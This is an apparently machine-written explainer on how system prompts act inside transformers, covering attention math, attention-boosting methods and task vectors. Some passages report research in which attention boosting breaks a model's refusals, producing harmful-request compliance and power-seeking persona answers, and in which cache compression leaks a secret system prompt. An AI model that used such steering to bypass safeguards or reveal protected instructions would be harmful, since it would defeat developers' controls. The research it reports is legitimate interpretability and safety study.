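# How system prompts steer a language model's outputs from the inside

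## How a system prompt enters a model's computation

A system prompt is text placed at the start of a language model's context, before the conversation, that governs how the model behaves in it. The developer of an application usually writes it. It may give the model a role, rules to follow or a format for its answers, and it can run from a few words to many pages. With different system prompts, the same model can serve as a tutor in one product and a coding assistant in another without further training. Fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains the model further and changes its weights, the billions of numbers set by earlier training. A system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so it can affect the model's behavior only through activations, the vectors that the model computes from the text while it runs.

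If the system prompt is "Answer only in French" and a user asks "Why is the sky blue?", a model that follows the system prompt will open its reply with a word like "Le" instead of "The".

### From messages to tokens

Chat software keeps a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, but a language model takes a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, describes the conversion in its guide *Chat templates*. Each chat model comes with a template that wraps every message in special tokens, including role tags that mark whose text it is. In the French example, the model receives a tag that opens the system message, the four words of the instruction, an end-of-message token, a tag for the user, the question, another end token, and a tag that opens the assistant's turn.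 Without that last tag, some models continue the user's message.

Even models built on the same base model can use different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, share no role tags, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong tags make such models drastically worse. The roles vary too. The common ones are system, user and assistant, but XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, the documentation of a training toolkit, notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss adds a "developer" role and keeps "system" for settings such as the reasoning effort and the knowledge cutoff.

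The template places the system prompt in the same token sequence as all the other text, not in a separate channel. Only its tags and its position at the front set it apart, and these are sometimes not enough for the model to distinguish it from other text.

### The residual stream

The model turns each token into a vector, and that vector then passes up through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. If h(ℓ) is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

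h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP).

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that processes each position separately. Since layers only add, the final vector equals the original token vector plus every layer's contribution, and a contribution stays until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the additive structure is part of the architecture, so it holds for models of any size.

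Only attention moves information from one position to another. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, here the tag that opens the assistant's turn. A final matrix turns that vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The instruction can make "Le" more probable than "The" only if attention has carried information from the instruction's positions to this one in one or more layers. The model then appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the procedure.

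### Attention and the stored prompt

Each layer contains a number of attention heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream at every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them short vectors. To update the last position, it compares that position's query q with the key kⱼ of each token j so far:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors, often 64 or 128. A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

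aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

The head's output is the weighted average of the values, o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. The head multiplies this by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the last position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing a model's internals, distinguishes the queries and keys, which determine where a head reads, from the value and output matrices, which determine what it copies. A head can therefore put a large weight on "French" and still copy nothing useful.

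A mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Because the system prompt comes first, the states at its positions are the same whatever the user asks. A token's state also never changes once the model has processed it. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that software therefore stores each token's keys and values at every layer, in a key-value cache, and reuses them when processing later tokens. By the time the user's message arrives, the system prompt amounts to a fixed set of keys and values. The model can fit the instructions to the question only at later positions, through their queries and the layers that process what those queries retrieve.

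Engineers often delete entries from a model's KV cache to save memory. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. The models stopped following some instructions after far fewer deletions than others. In prompts with several instructions, Llama 3 almost always obeyed those about the language of the answer while the cache was nearly complete, but its compliance fell quickly as more entries were deleted. In another test, the system prompt contained a directive and an order not to reveal it. Several deletion rules happened to discard more entries of the order than of the directive, and the models kept following the directive but recited it when a user asked. At the highest deletion rates they recited less, because too little of the text was left to recite.

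### Reading the prompt at second hand

A later token can pick up the instruction by attending to it directly. It can also attend to a token in between, such as the question mark after "blue", whose state may already contain information it received from "French" in a lower layer.

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, measured how far the second route can go. Their models, of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, translated between English and French from a prompt with an instruction and five worked examples. They blocked all attention to the instruction and examples from a chosen layer upwards, then repeated the test with the starting layer one step higher each time. Translation failed when the block started in the low layers. As the starting layer moved up through a few middle layers, the scores rose steeply, in places by more than 20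 points of BLEU (a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation), and then levelled off. They levelled off somewhere between layers 13 and 18 in the 32-layer Llama models, depending on the direction of translation, and at about layer 25 in GPT-Neo, which also has 32 layers. Beyond that point, the positions of the sentence to be translated already encoded the task, so the upper layers no longer needed to attend to the instruction or examples.

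A control experiment supports that interpretation. When the block also covered the source sentence, the models needed attention until a much later layer, so the upper layers were still reading the sentence but no longer needed the instruction. However, the lower layers could still read the prompt for each new token, and "translate this" is a very compact task. A system prompt with thirty separate rules may well need more rereading.

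### The prompt's share of a head

How much of a head's output comes from the system prompt has an exact answer. Write P for the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the system prompt's tokens and R for the same sum over all the other tokens. The head's output is

o = (Σ over prompt of exp(sⱼ)vⱼ + Σ over rest of exp(sⱼ)vⱼ) / (P + R).

Multiply and divide the first sum by P and the second by R:

o = P/(P + R) × (Σ over prompt of exp(sⱼ)vⱼ / P) + R/(P + R) × (Σ over rest of exp(sⱼ)vⱼ / R)

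Each large bracket is now an ordinary attention output, the one the head would give if it could see only that group of tokens. Call them A for the prompt and B for the rest, and let w = P/(P + R). Then

o = w·A + (1 − w)·B.

The number w is the sum of the attention weights on the system prompt. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived this split for prefix tuning, a method that puts trained vectors instead of words in front of the input, but the algebra works for any division of the tokens into two groups. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the prefix as a gate. The prefix takes a share w of the attention, and the weights of all other tokens are multiplied by 1 − w, so their relative proportions don't change.

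Suppose the system prompt has 50 tokens in a context of 500 and every token gets the same score. Then the ratio of P to R is 50 to 450, and w = 0.1. If the score of each prompt token rises by ln 9, about 2.2, the exponential multiplies P by 9, so P equals R and w = 0.5. A further rise of the same size would bring w to 0.9. Modest increases in score can therefore shift most of a head's attention to the prompt. At equal scores, w falls as the conversation grows, because the prompt still has only 50 tokens.

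The split is exact within one layer, given the queries, keys and values that arrive there. It misses some of the prompt's influence, because above the first layer the other tokens' representations already contain information from the prompt. Their part, B, may therefore push the output towards French, so a head with w close to zero can still pass the instruction on.

### Attention that carries nothing

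The example used equal scores for simplicity. In most trained models, one token receives far more attention than its content warrants. This token, called an attention sink, is nearly always the first, and often a marker with no meaning of its own. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the weights must add up to 1 even when nothing is relevant to a head, so the surplus has to go to some token. The paper cites measurements on a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across all layers and 83% in one of them.

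This attention has little effect. The first token can attend only to itself, so its state holds nothing from the instruction that follows it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reports that models also learn to give sink tokens small value vectors. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, explains that a head's output can be no longer than the weighted average of the lengths of the values it reads, so a head that attends mostly to tiny values adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The 2025 paper also raises the possibility that sinks help by slowing the mixing of information between tokens.

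The sink sits right beside the system prompt, so it can mislead anyone who measures w. In the earlier context of 500 tokens, suppose the first of the prompt's 50 tokens is a sink that receives 46.7% of the attention, and the other 499 tokens share the rest equally. The prompt then receives 52% of the attention in total, but the 49 tokens that carry its content receive only 5%. *BOS Summary* (2026) proposes to use the wasted attention by letting the first token attend to the whole prompt at one chosen layer, so that later tokens find a summary in the place they already attend to.

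### Why a base model needs more training

Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which only continues text plausibly. Given "Answer only in French" and a question, it might answer in French, or it might write a second question, as on an exam sheet. Post-training, the fine-tuning stages that follow, makes the model likely to follow instructions by training it on conversations in its own template in which the assistant does so.

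Sia and colleagues found that two older base models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, scored close to zero when given an instruction to translate but no examples. Their comparison of Llama 7B with its chat version is more informative about the mechanism. Both models stopped needing to attend to the prompt at about the same layer, but the chat version did better when attention to the examples was blocked from a lower layer onward and the instruction stayed visible. At least on this task, post-training seems to have improved the model's use of the instruction without changing where in the network the instruction takes effect.

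### Four kinds of evidence

Attention weights are easy to plot, but they don't reliably show which tokens a model's predictions depend on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the evidence. Researchers have altered attention patterns drastically without changing a model's predictions. Deleting heavily attended tokens often did little harm, while deleting lightly attended ones sometimes did a great deal. Stronger claims about system prompts rest on probing, patching, steering and removal. These methods all need access to activations, so most published work uses open models, roughly between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to the largest commercial models.

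Researchers use probing to find out what information an activation contains. For example, they collect the state at the last position under "Answer only in French" and under "Answer only in German", and train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell the two apart. High accuracy shows that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the French prompt sets one coordinate of that state to +1 and the German prompt sets it to −1, but everything later in the model multiplies this coordinate by zero. The probe is right every time, even though the coordinate has no effect on the reply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats probes as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test.

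Activation patching is one such test. The researcher runs the model twice, once with the French prompt and once without, and copies an activation from the first run into the second. The measure is the change in some output F, for instance the score of "Le" minus the score of "The":

ΔF = F(with the copied activation) − F(without it)

If the reply switches to French, the copied state carried enough of the instruction to produce the behaviour. A null result is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or position.

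In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream during an ordinary run and observes the model's behaviour. The vector is often the average state under one kind of prompt minus the average under another. Success proves that the direction can push the model towards French, but not that a written prompt pushes it along the same direction. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a direction that switches refusals on and off need not be the only way the model represents them.

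Removal works the other way round. The researcher takes something out and looks for damage. The deleted cache entries and the blocked attention described above are both removal experiments. Others set a head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, which is less likely to produce a state that the model never meets in normal use. It is also possible to remove only what a probe has found, by subtracting from the state h its component along the probe's direction u:

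h′ = h − (h · u / ‖u‖²) u

Removing the idle coordinate in the example would leave the reply unchanged, which would show that the probe's perfect score is irrelevant to the reply. But a reply can also stay the same when the model was using the part that was removed, because models contain many duplicates, as Kadem and Zheng stress. If two heads both carry the instruction, removing either one may have no visible effect, and the answer returns to English only when both are removed.

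## What happens when attention to the instruction is raised

If a head's output is w·A + (1 − w)·B, a larger w should pull the output towards the instruction. Researchers can test this by editing the attention weights while the model writes its answer, without changing its parameters or the prompt's wording. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced this technique, called PASTA, in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. They wanted an equivalent of bold type because emphasis marks in the prompt worked badly. On a task that asked for answers in JSON, a data format, asterisks around the instruction cut LLaMA-7B's rate of valid output from 60% to 19%. Increasing selected heads' attention to the same words raised the rate to 97%.

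### Multiplying and renormalising

At each step of generation, the head first computes its attention weights as usual. The software then multiplies the weights on the instruction's tokens by a factor M and leaves the others alone. The weights now add up to (1 − w) + Mw, which is more than 1, so the software divides each of them by that sum. The instruction's new share is

w′ = Mw / (1 − w + Mw).

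With w = 0.1 and M = 5, this gives 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36. The combined share of all other tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.64.

Adding ln M to the score of every instruction token before the softmax has the same effect. Since exp(s + ln M) = M·exp(s), this multiplies each instruction token's exponential by M, and the softmax then divides by the new total. For M = 5, ln M is about 1.6. The instruction tokens keep their weights relative to one another, as do the other tokens, so within one layer the edit leaves A and B unchanged and alters only the proportions in which the head mixes them.

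PASTA raises attention to the instruction by multiplying the attention weights of all other tokens by 0.01. After renormalisation, this is equivalent to multiplying the instruction's weights by M = 100, which raises the instruction's share of a head's attention from w = 0.1 to 0.92.

Boosting attention to the instruction can have much less effect if the boosted span includes the attention sink. In a head that gives 47% of its attention to the sink and 5% to the words of the instruction, a boost of M = 5 raises the words' share to 21% if the span leaves out the sink. If the span includes it, the sink's share rises to 76% and the words' share rises to only 8%.

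### A comparison on fifteen tasks

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) tested a method called InstABoost, which adds one constant to the instruction's attention scores in every head of every layer. They tested it mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each task put a short instruction in front of questions. Six tasks asked for an emotion, four for a persona that seeks power or wealth, two for compliance with harmful requests, two for correct answers and one for non-toxic completions. For each task, they chose the strength of the boost, M, between 1 and 20 using separate validation questions, and ruled out settings that made the text too garbled.

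The baselines included the model without the instruction, the model with the plain instruction, several kinds of steering vector, PASTA and SpotLight. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, designed SpotLight to act only on heads where w, the share of attention on the instruction, is below a target. It multiplies the instruction's attention weights by target/w and then renormalises all the weights. For a head with w = 0.02 and a target of 0.1, the factor is 5 and w rises to 0.093, just under the target.

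The table gives the percentage of successful answers, averaged within each type of task.

| Task type | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 4.3 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Persona | 16.0 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Harmful requests | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Correct answers | 59.0 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Non-toxic completion | 5.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

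Leaving aside the harmful requests, boosting helped most with fear, where success rose from 50% to 92%, and sadness, where it rose from 60% to 94%. One persona question asked the model to choose between itself and a veteran as the highest-ranking US military officer. When told to answer as if seeking power, the model still chose the veteran until the instruction was boosted, and then it chose itself. On the trivia questions, the model scored 52% with no instruction, with the instruction, and with the instruction boosted, which makes sense because the instruction to answer correctly contains no facts for a head to copy. The second model, gemma-7b-it, had less consistent results on personas. Its success on open questions about wealth rose from 38% to 84%, but on those about power it stayed at about 35%.

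Boosting attention to the instruction clearly disrupted refusals, but the 59.4% success rate on harmful requests is less impressive than it looks. A random steering vector scored 82.5% on the same tasks. The score also doesn't measure how often the model followed the instruction, because success was judged by a classifier that labels text as harmful. The instruction was to begin with "Sure," and then answer. In one published sample, a request for a tutorial on hacking a financial institution, the boosted model did neither and instead introduced itself as a malicious actor.

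Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight more broadly, on seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and kept SpotLight's target at 0.1 throughout. The share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction rose from 42% to 51% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 45% to 54% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 49% to 55% in Qwen2.5 72B. With ten instructions per prompt, the share for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 16% to 23%, so it still broke at least one instruction in most cases. The method also works on text that isn't an instruction. Highlighting the relevant facts in a question-answering test raised the same model's share of exact answers from 54% to 59%.

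### Why competing text loses ground

To explain the effect, Guardieiro and colleagues use an idealised layer that applies rules found in the text. Suppose m rules from the instruction and k competing rules apply at some step, all with equal scores. After a boost by M, the competing text must push harder by a factor of about

(mM + k) / (m + k)

to override the instruction in the same way. With m = 1, k = 9 and M = 5, the factor is 1.4. This is the same 1.4 as in the earlier example: the boost divided every other token's weight by it, so those tokens need that much more force for the same effect. If half of the applicable rules come from the instruction, the factor is 3. It shrinks towards 1 as k grows, and in this idealisation k grows with every step of generation, so a fixed boost protects less in a long answer.

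The prediction was tested on a small model trained to solve logic puzzles. Adversarial text at the end of a puzzle could make the model forget a fact or skip a rule, but the larger the boost, the more times the text had to be repeated to cause the failure. On puzzles without adversarial text, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at a boost of M ≈ 12. These puzzles are much tidier than a real system prompt, whose rules can be vague or overlap.

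### Which heads matter

PASTA depends on choosing the right heads. Zhang and colleagues edited one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, ranked the heads by how well the model performed, and kept those that ranked high on every task. Editing between 50 and 100 heads worked best in LLaMA-7B. The model did worse on the JSON task when they edited all heads than when they edited none.

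SpotLight and InstABoost edit all heads and still improve on the plain prompt. The results most likely conflict because the edits differ in strength. A factor of 100 in every head leaves almost no attention for the rest of the text, whereas InstABoost stays at or below 20 and SpotLight's usual target is only a tenth of the attention. The models also differ, since LLaMA-7B is a base model and the later studies used instruction-tuned ones.

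Venkateswaran and Contractor also tried narrower edits on Llama 3.1 8B. Boosting a single head, or all the heads in a single layer, gave erratic results that were often worse than the unedited model's. Boosting one head in each layer gave better results than the unedited model, and boosting every head gave the best. Many heads at many depths seem to be involved in processing the instruction, which fits the duplication that makes removal experiments hard to interpret.

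Multiplying attention to the instruction by a constant factor mainly affects heads that already attend to it. With M = 5, a head's share rises only from w = 0.001 to 0.005, while a head with w = 0.1 rises to 0.36. SpotLight instead mainly affects heads that attend little to the instruction. With a target of 0.1, it multiplies the instruction's weights in the first head by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. This forces heads that may have had other functions to attend to the instruction.

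### The cost of boosting too hard

Raising w reduces the attention to everything else, including the question, which can make answers less accurate. In PASTA, the JSON task asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a person's occupation. Raising attention to the instruction increased valid output from 29% to 92%, but the share of answers with the right occupation fell from 25% to 19%.

SpotLight at high targets fails in a similar way. When a model with a target of 0.4 was instructed to sound sad and asked "How do you define art?", it wrote only about its sadness. A judge model that scored relevance rated InstABoost's answers as on topic even at M = 19, but it was instructed to ignore correctness. When asked about the world's longest river, the model with the plain instruction named the Nile in a sad tone, while the boosted model wrote sadly about the river but had not named it by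 the end of the printed sample.

The refusal tests are the most relevant to system prompts. Venkateswaran and Contractor wrote system prompts that listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to questions about them. SpotLight raised Llama 3.1 8B's use of that exact reply by 28%. The researchers also asked harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "blow up" on social media. At SpotLight's usual attention target, the models still answered most of these, but higher targets made them refuse more of both the forbidden and the harmless questions. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question. More attention to a rule against certain topics apparently made the models apply it to questions outside those topics.

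SpotLight also increased Llama 3.1 8B's average response time on IFEval from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, point out that earlier methods need the full table of attention weights, which fast implementations never store. Their method edits the keys of the highlighted tokens instead, which raises the attention scores before the model computes any weights.

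### Attention as a guide to steering

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) use attention to decide where to extract a steering vector, whereas the studies so far change attention itself. They collected activations for 400 statements, half of them with a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and trained an algorithm to find the direction that separates the two halves. Earlier work took the activation from the same token in every layer. Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token separately for each layer, taking whichever of four tokens at the end of the prompt attended most to the prefix. All four are part of the tag that opens the assistant's turn.

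The test covered 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and fields of expertise, with GPT-4o judging the steered answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token used in earlier work gave a success rate of 49.3%, and choosing the token by attention gave 78.2%. The best single token reached 61.3%, so the fairer estimate of the gain is 17 points. Also using the chosen token's attention to the prefix as the label, instead of 1 for every prompt with the prefix and 0 for every prompt without it, raised the rate to about 95%. A prefix about fear of snakes should affect an answer about someone's greatest fear more than an answer about the colour of the sky, and the graded labels can reflect that.

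Larger models gave mixed results. Graded labels raised the rate from 75% to 83% in Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 83% to 73% in Llama 3.1 70B, where they needed three times as much data to catch up.

Davarmanesh and colleagues chose layers by testing whether each head's attention to the prefix was higher than chance, shuffling the head's attention weights 500 times. They left the first token out of the shuffling because it acts as an attention sink. On a sample of 25 concepts, steering the layers with the most significant attention worked much better than steering those with the least. The selected layers were mostly in the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, but in the larger models they varied with the model family and the concept.

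### Do attention weights measure influence?

The boosting experiments establish that attention is a causal route by which instructions affect a model's output. When the researchers increased only the heads' attention to the instruction, the models followed it more often. This result does not imply that attention weights without boosting measure how much an instruction matters.

For example, one head might give the instruction an attention weight of 0.5 but copy a vector of length 0.1 from it, contributing 0.05 to the residual stream. A second head might give it a weight of only 0.05 but copy a vector of length 4, contributing 0.2. Multiplying the instruction's weight by M = 5 and renormalizing raises these contributions to 0.08 and 0.83. Nearly all of the increase comes from the second head, so ranking the heads by their original attention weights would misjudge which one has the larger effect.

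A uniform boost can't test the ranking of tokens either, because it multiplies all the instruction's weights by the same number. If the model attends more to "French" than to "only", it still does so after the boost, so the improvement doesn't show which word caused it.

This dispute is older than the boosting methods. Kadem and Zheng trace it to 2019, when Jain and Wallace published the experiments described earlier that altered attention patterns, and Serrano and Smith published the ones that deleted tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be plausible, or look sensible to people, without being faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg later turned faithfulness into tests. Removing what an explanation marks as important should do serious damage, and removing what it marks as unimportant should do little. Boosting experiments remove nothing, so they can't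 show that attention weights pass these tests.

Davarmanesh and colleagues provide the best evidence here that natural attention weights carry useful information. Choosing tokens by their attention to the prefix worked better than choosing them by how much the prefix changed their activations. However, they compared four neighbouring tokens by their total attention to the whole prefix, which is a much coarser use of the weights than inferring the influence of each word.

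## Task vectors extracted from written instructions

Boosting attention to an instruction makes a model follow it more often, but doesn't show what the attention heads copy from it. They might copy a compact representation of the task that is the same however the prompt is worded. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this idea with pairs of prompts that should produce the same answer, such as "Cairo" for "Egypt". One prompt lists examples (Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago, France and Paris), and the other gives the instruction "Map a country to its capital city".

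Davidson and colleagues found that the two prompts activate mostly different attention heads and don't produce the same internal state. A single detector might therefore not recognise the task in every form.

### Vectors from examples

The method comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model compresses the examples into a single vector and then applies it to the question. They called this vector a task vector, a term other researchers use for the difference between two sets of weights.

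In their test of the capitals task, the model reads the examples, a dummy question such as "Peru", and an arrow that marks where the answer belongs. The researchers copy the residual-stream state at the arrow after a middle layer. They then run the model on "Egypt" and an arrow, without examples, and replace the arrow's state at that layer with the copy. Because the copy comes from a question about Peru, it can't contain the answer "Cairo". Over 18 tasks with one-token answers, seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without examples or the copied state, they reached only 10 to 20%.

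A copied state contains much besides the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) isolated a more effective vector, called a function vector, by adding up the average outputs of a few attention heads. The paper tested it on six tasks, using only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples. With no examples, GPT-J answered 5.5% of them correctly. Adding its average state from prompts with examples raised this to 9.5%, while adding a function vector built from ten heads instead raised it to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, a function vector from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%.

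The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but when the country-capital vector was added, it continued with Amsterdam. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, so Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers further processing in later layers instead of directly making an answer more likely.

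### Extracting a vector from an instruction

Davidson and colleagues replaced the examples with written instructions. They gave a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, examples of each task and had it write a few hundred instructions, some short and some long. One for the capitals task was "Map country names to their capitals". For every model and task, they kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy and combined each with 20 questions that the model answered correctly, making 100 prompts.

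The next step is to average each head's output. Let aₕ(p) be the vector that head h adds to the residual stream at the last token of prompt p, and let āₕ be its average over the 100 prompts. The countries differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging removes most of what is specific to Egypt and keeps what the prompts share, including the task.

To find out which heads matter, the researchers needed a prompt that asked about Egypt but gave no clue to the task. When the prompt used examples, they could simply shuffle the answers, so that Japan might be paired with Santiago. An instruction has no obvious shuffled version, so they replaced it with text of similar length and probability. They used random tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks. The replacements for "Country to capital city correlation" included "A major German defensive position" and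 "English to German dictionary lookup".

Call such an uninformative prompt p̃. The researchers run the model on it twice, once unchanged and once with the output of head h set to its average from the informative prompts. The head's score, known as its causal indirect effect, is the change in the probability of the right answer:

CIE(h) = f(p̃, with aₕ set to āₕ)[Cairo] − f(p̃)[Cairo]

Here f(p̃)[Cairo] is the probability the model gives to the first token of "Cairo". If it rises from 2% to 5%, the head scores 0.03. The method is activation patching with an average activation in place of a single one.

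They averaged the scores over tasks, over short and long instructions and over the different replacements, and kept the 20 highest-scoring heads. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

v = Σ āₕ, over the top 20 heads

The researchers use the same 20 heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. Finally, they give the model a question about Egypt with no instruction and add v to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers (after layer 9 of 28 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and layer 11 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter ones). If the model now answers "Cairo", the vector has had the same effect as the instruction.

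### Accuracy without an instruction

The study covered 50 tasks, such as translating a word, finding its antonym or picking the fruit from a list of animals. The 12 models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama and OLMo-2 families. They answered fewer than 20% of the questions correctly without an instruction, but the best models answered more than 50% correctly with the function vector.

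That is still well below what the instruction itself achieves. The post-trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters answered 83% and 85% correctly when the prompt contained one of the five best instructions. The vector did poorly when the researchers added it to a prompt with shuffled examples, where vectors built from examples did best.

Adding the instruction vector and the example vector together usually worked better than adding either one alone. The two may carry different information, or the combination may work better simply because two vectors change the model's activations more than one does. To test the second explanation, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. In some models this worked as well as combining the two kinds, or better. That happened less often when they chose the best layer for each model or tested a vector in the setting it didn't come from.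 Some of the benefit therefore comes from the larger change in activations, but the study doesn't establish how much.

### Instruction heads and example heads

In the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, 7 of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples, compared with only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter models. Both overlaps are small but larger than expected by chance, since these models have 672 and 1,024 heads, and two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average. Some heads evidently help whether the task is given as instructions or as examples, and most of these shared heads are in later layers.

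The count depends on the researchers' cutoff of 20, which is more arbitrary for instructions than for examples. In the four main Llama models, the average score of the top example heads was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the top instruction heads. Davidson and colleagues infer that models spread the processing of instructions over more heads.

They then tested how well each set of heads works for the other kind of prompt. The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentage points of probability for the right answer.

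| Heads chosen using | Score on example prompts | Score on instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The instruction heads help more with example prompts (0.37) than the example heads help with instruction prompts (0.19). The other three models show the same pattern. Davidson and colleagues think this suggests that learning from examples is more basic to these models, while following instructions uses heads that play only a minor part in learning from examples.

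The scores alone only weakly support this, because the best heads score much higher on example prompts than on instructions. The instruction heads score 25% as high as the example heads on example prompts, and the example heads score 28% as high as the instruction heads on instructions. By this measure the asymmetry is slightly reversed, and it is reversed more strongly in the other three models.

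A second test supports their reading better. The researchers built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and recording those heads' average outputs on the other. Accuracy usually fell less when the heads were chosen with instructions and the outputs came from examples than with the reverse. Vectors from unrelated or low-scoring heads did no better than using no vector, so the choice of heads matters.

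### What post-training changes

Vectors extracted from instructions worked much better in post-trained models than in base models. OLMo-2 shows when the change occurs, because its developers released the model after each stage of training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, instruction vectors were weakest in the base model. They improved after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample responses, and again after preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, added little. Vectors extracted from examples worked at every stage.

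The base model can follow instructions. It answered 82% of the questions correctly with its five best instructions in the prompt, compared with 84% for the final model. Post-training mainly changed how much of the instruction's effect the researchers could capture in one vector, and barely changed how well the model did these tasks.

Some base models could use a vector that they didn't produce. Davidson and colleagues added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. Accuracy rose substantially in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B, nearly to the level of the post-trained versions. In the two smaller Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. At least in the first three models, the later layers could turn such a vector into the right answer even without post-training.

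In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) examined the same family with a different method. They copied the state at the last token of an instruction, usually a full stop, into a filler token in front of a question that had no instruction. This improved the rank of the right answer, so the model had already summarised the instruction before it reached the question. A linear probe distinguished the tasks using these summaries with more than 98% accuracy, in both base and post-trained models.

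Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced how information flows from the summary to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. The active attention heads were nearly the same across tasks in the early layers but differed in the later ones. They conclude that the summary determines which later heads become active, and that it acquires this role only through post-training. This fits the transfer result if a base model's summary identifies the task but lacks something the later layers need, and a post-trained model's vector supplies it. The evidence that the summary determines which heads become active is limited, because the tracing followed only the tokens that each head attended to most, and attention weights are an unreliable guide to influence.

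Their copying experiments also raise a problem for scoring heads one at a time. When they copied the summary at two layers together, such as layers 3 and 7, the effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. If heads combine in the same way, a head that helps only alongside another will score low on its own, and Davidson and colleagues' ranking could miss it.

### What a single vector can express

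Most of the 50 tasks ask for one word and apply one rule to every input. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical reason to expect trouble with other kinds of task. They study a simplified transformer that learns a linear rule y = Wx from examples, where x is the input, y the answer and W a matrix. Each example contributes a term yxᵀ to the model's estimate of W. In their account, a task vector behaves like one example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. The estimate then consists of a single term:

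W = abᵀ

where a is the blended answer and b the blended input. For any input x, this gives Wx = (b·x)a, so every output points along a.

If the task works in both directions, turning x into y and y into x, then both x and y are outputs, so both point along a, and y = cx for some number c. Applying W again gives x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x. So c must be 1 or −1, and the only two-way tasks are copying the input and reversing its sign.

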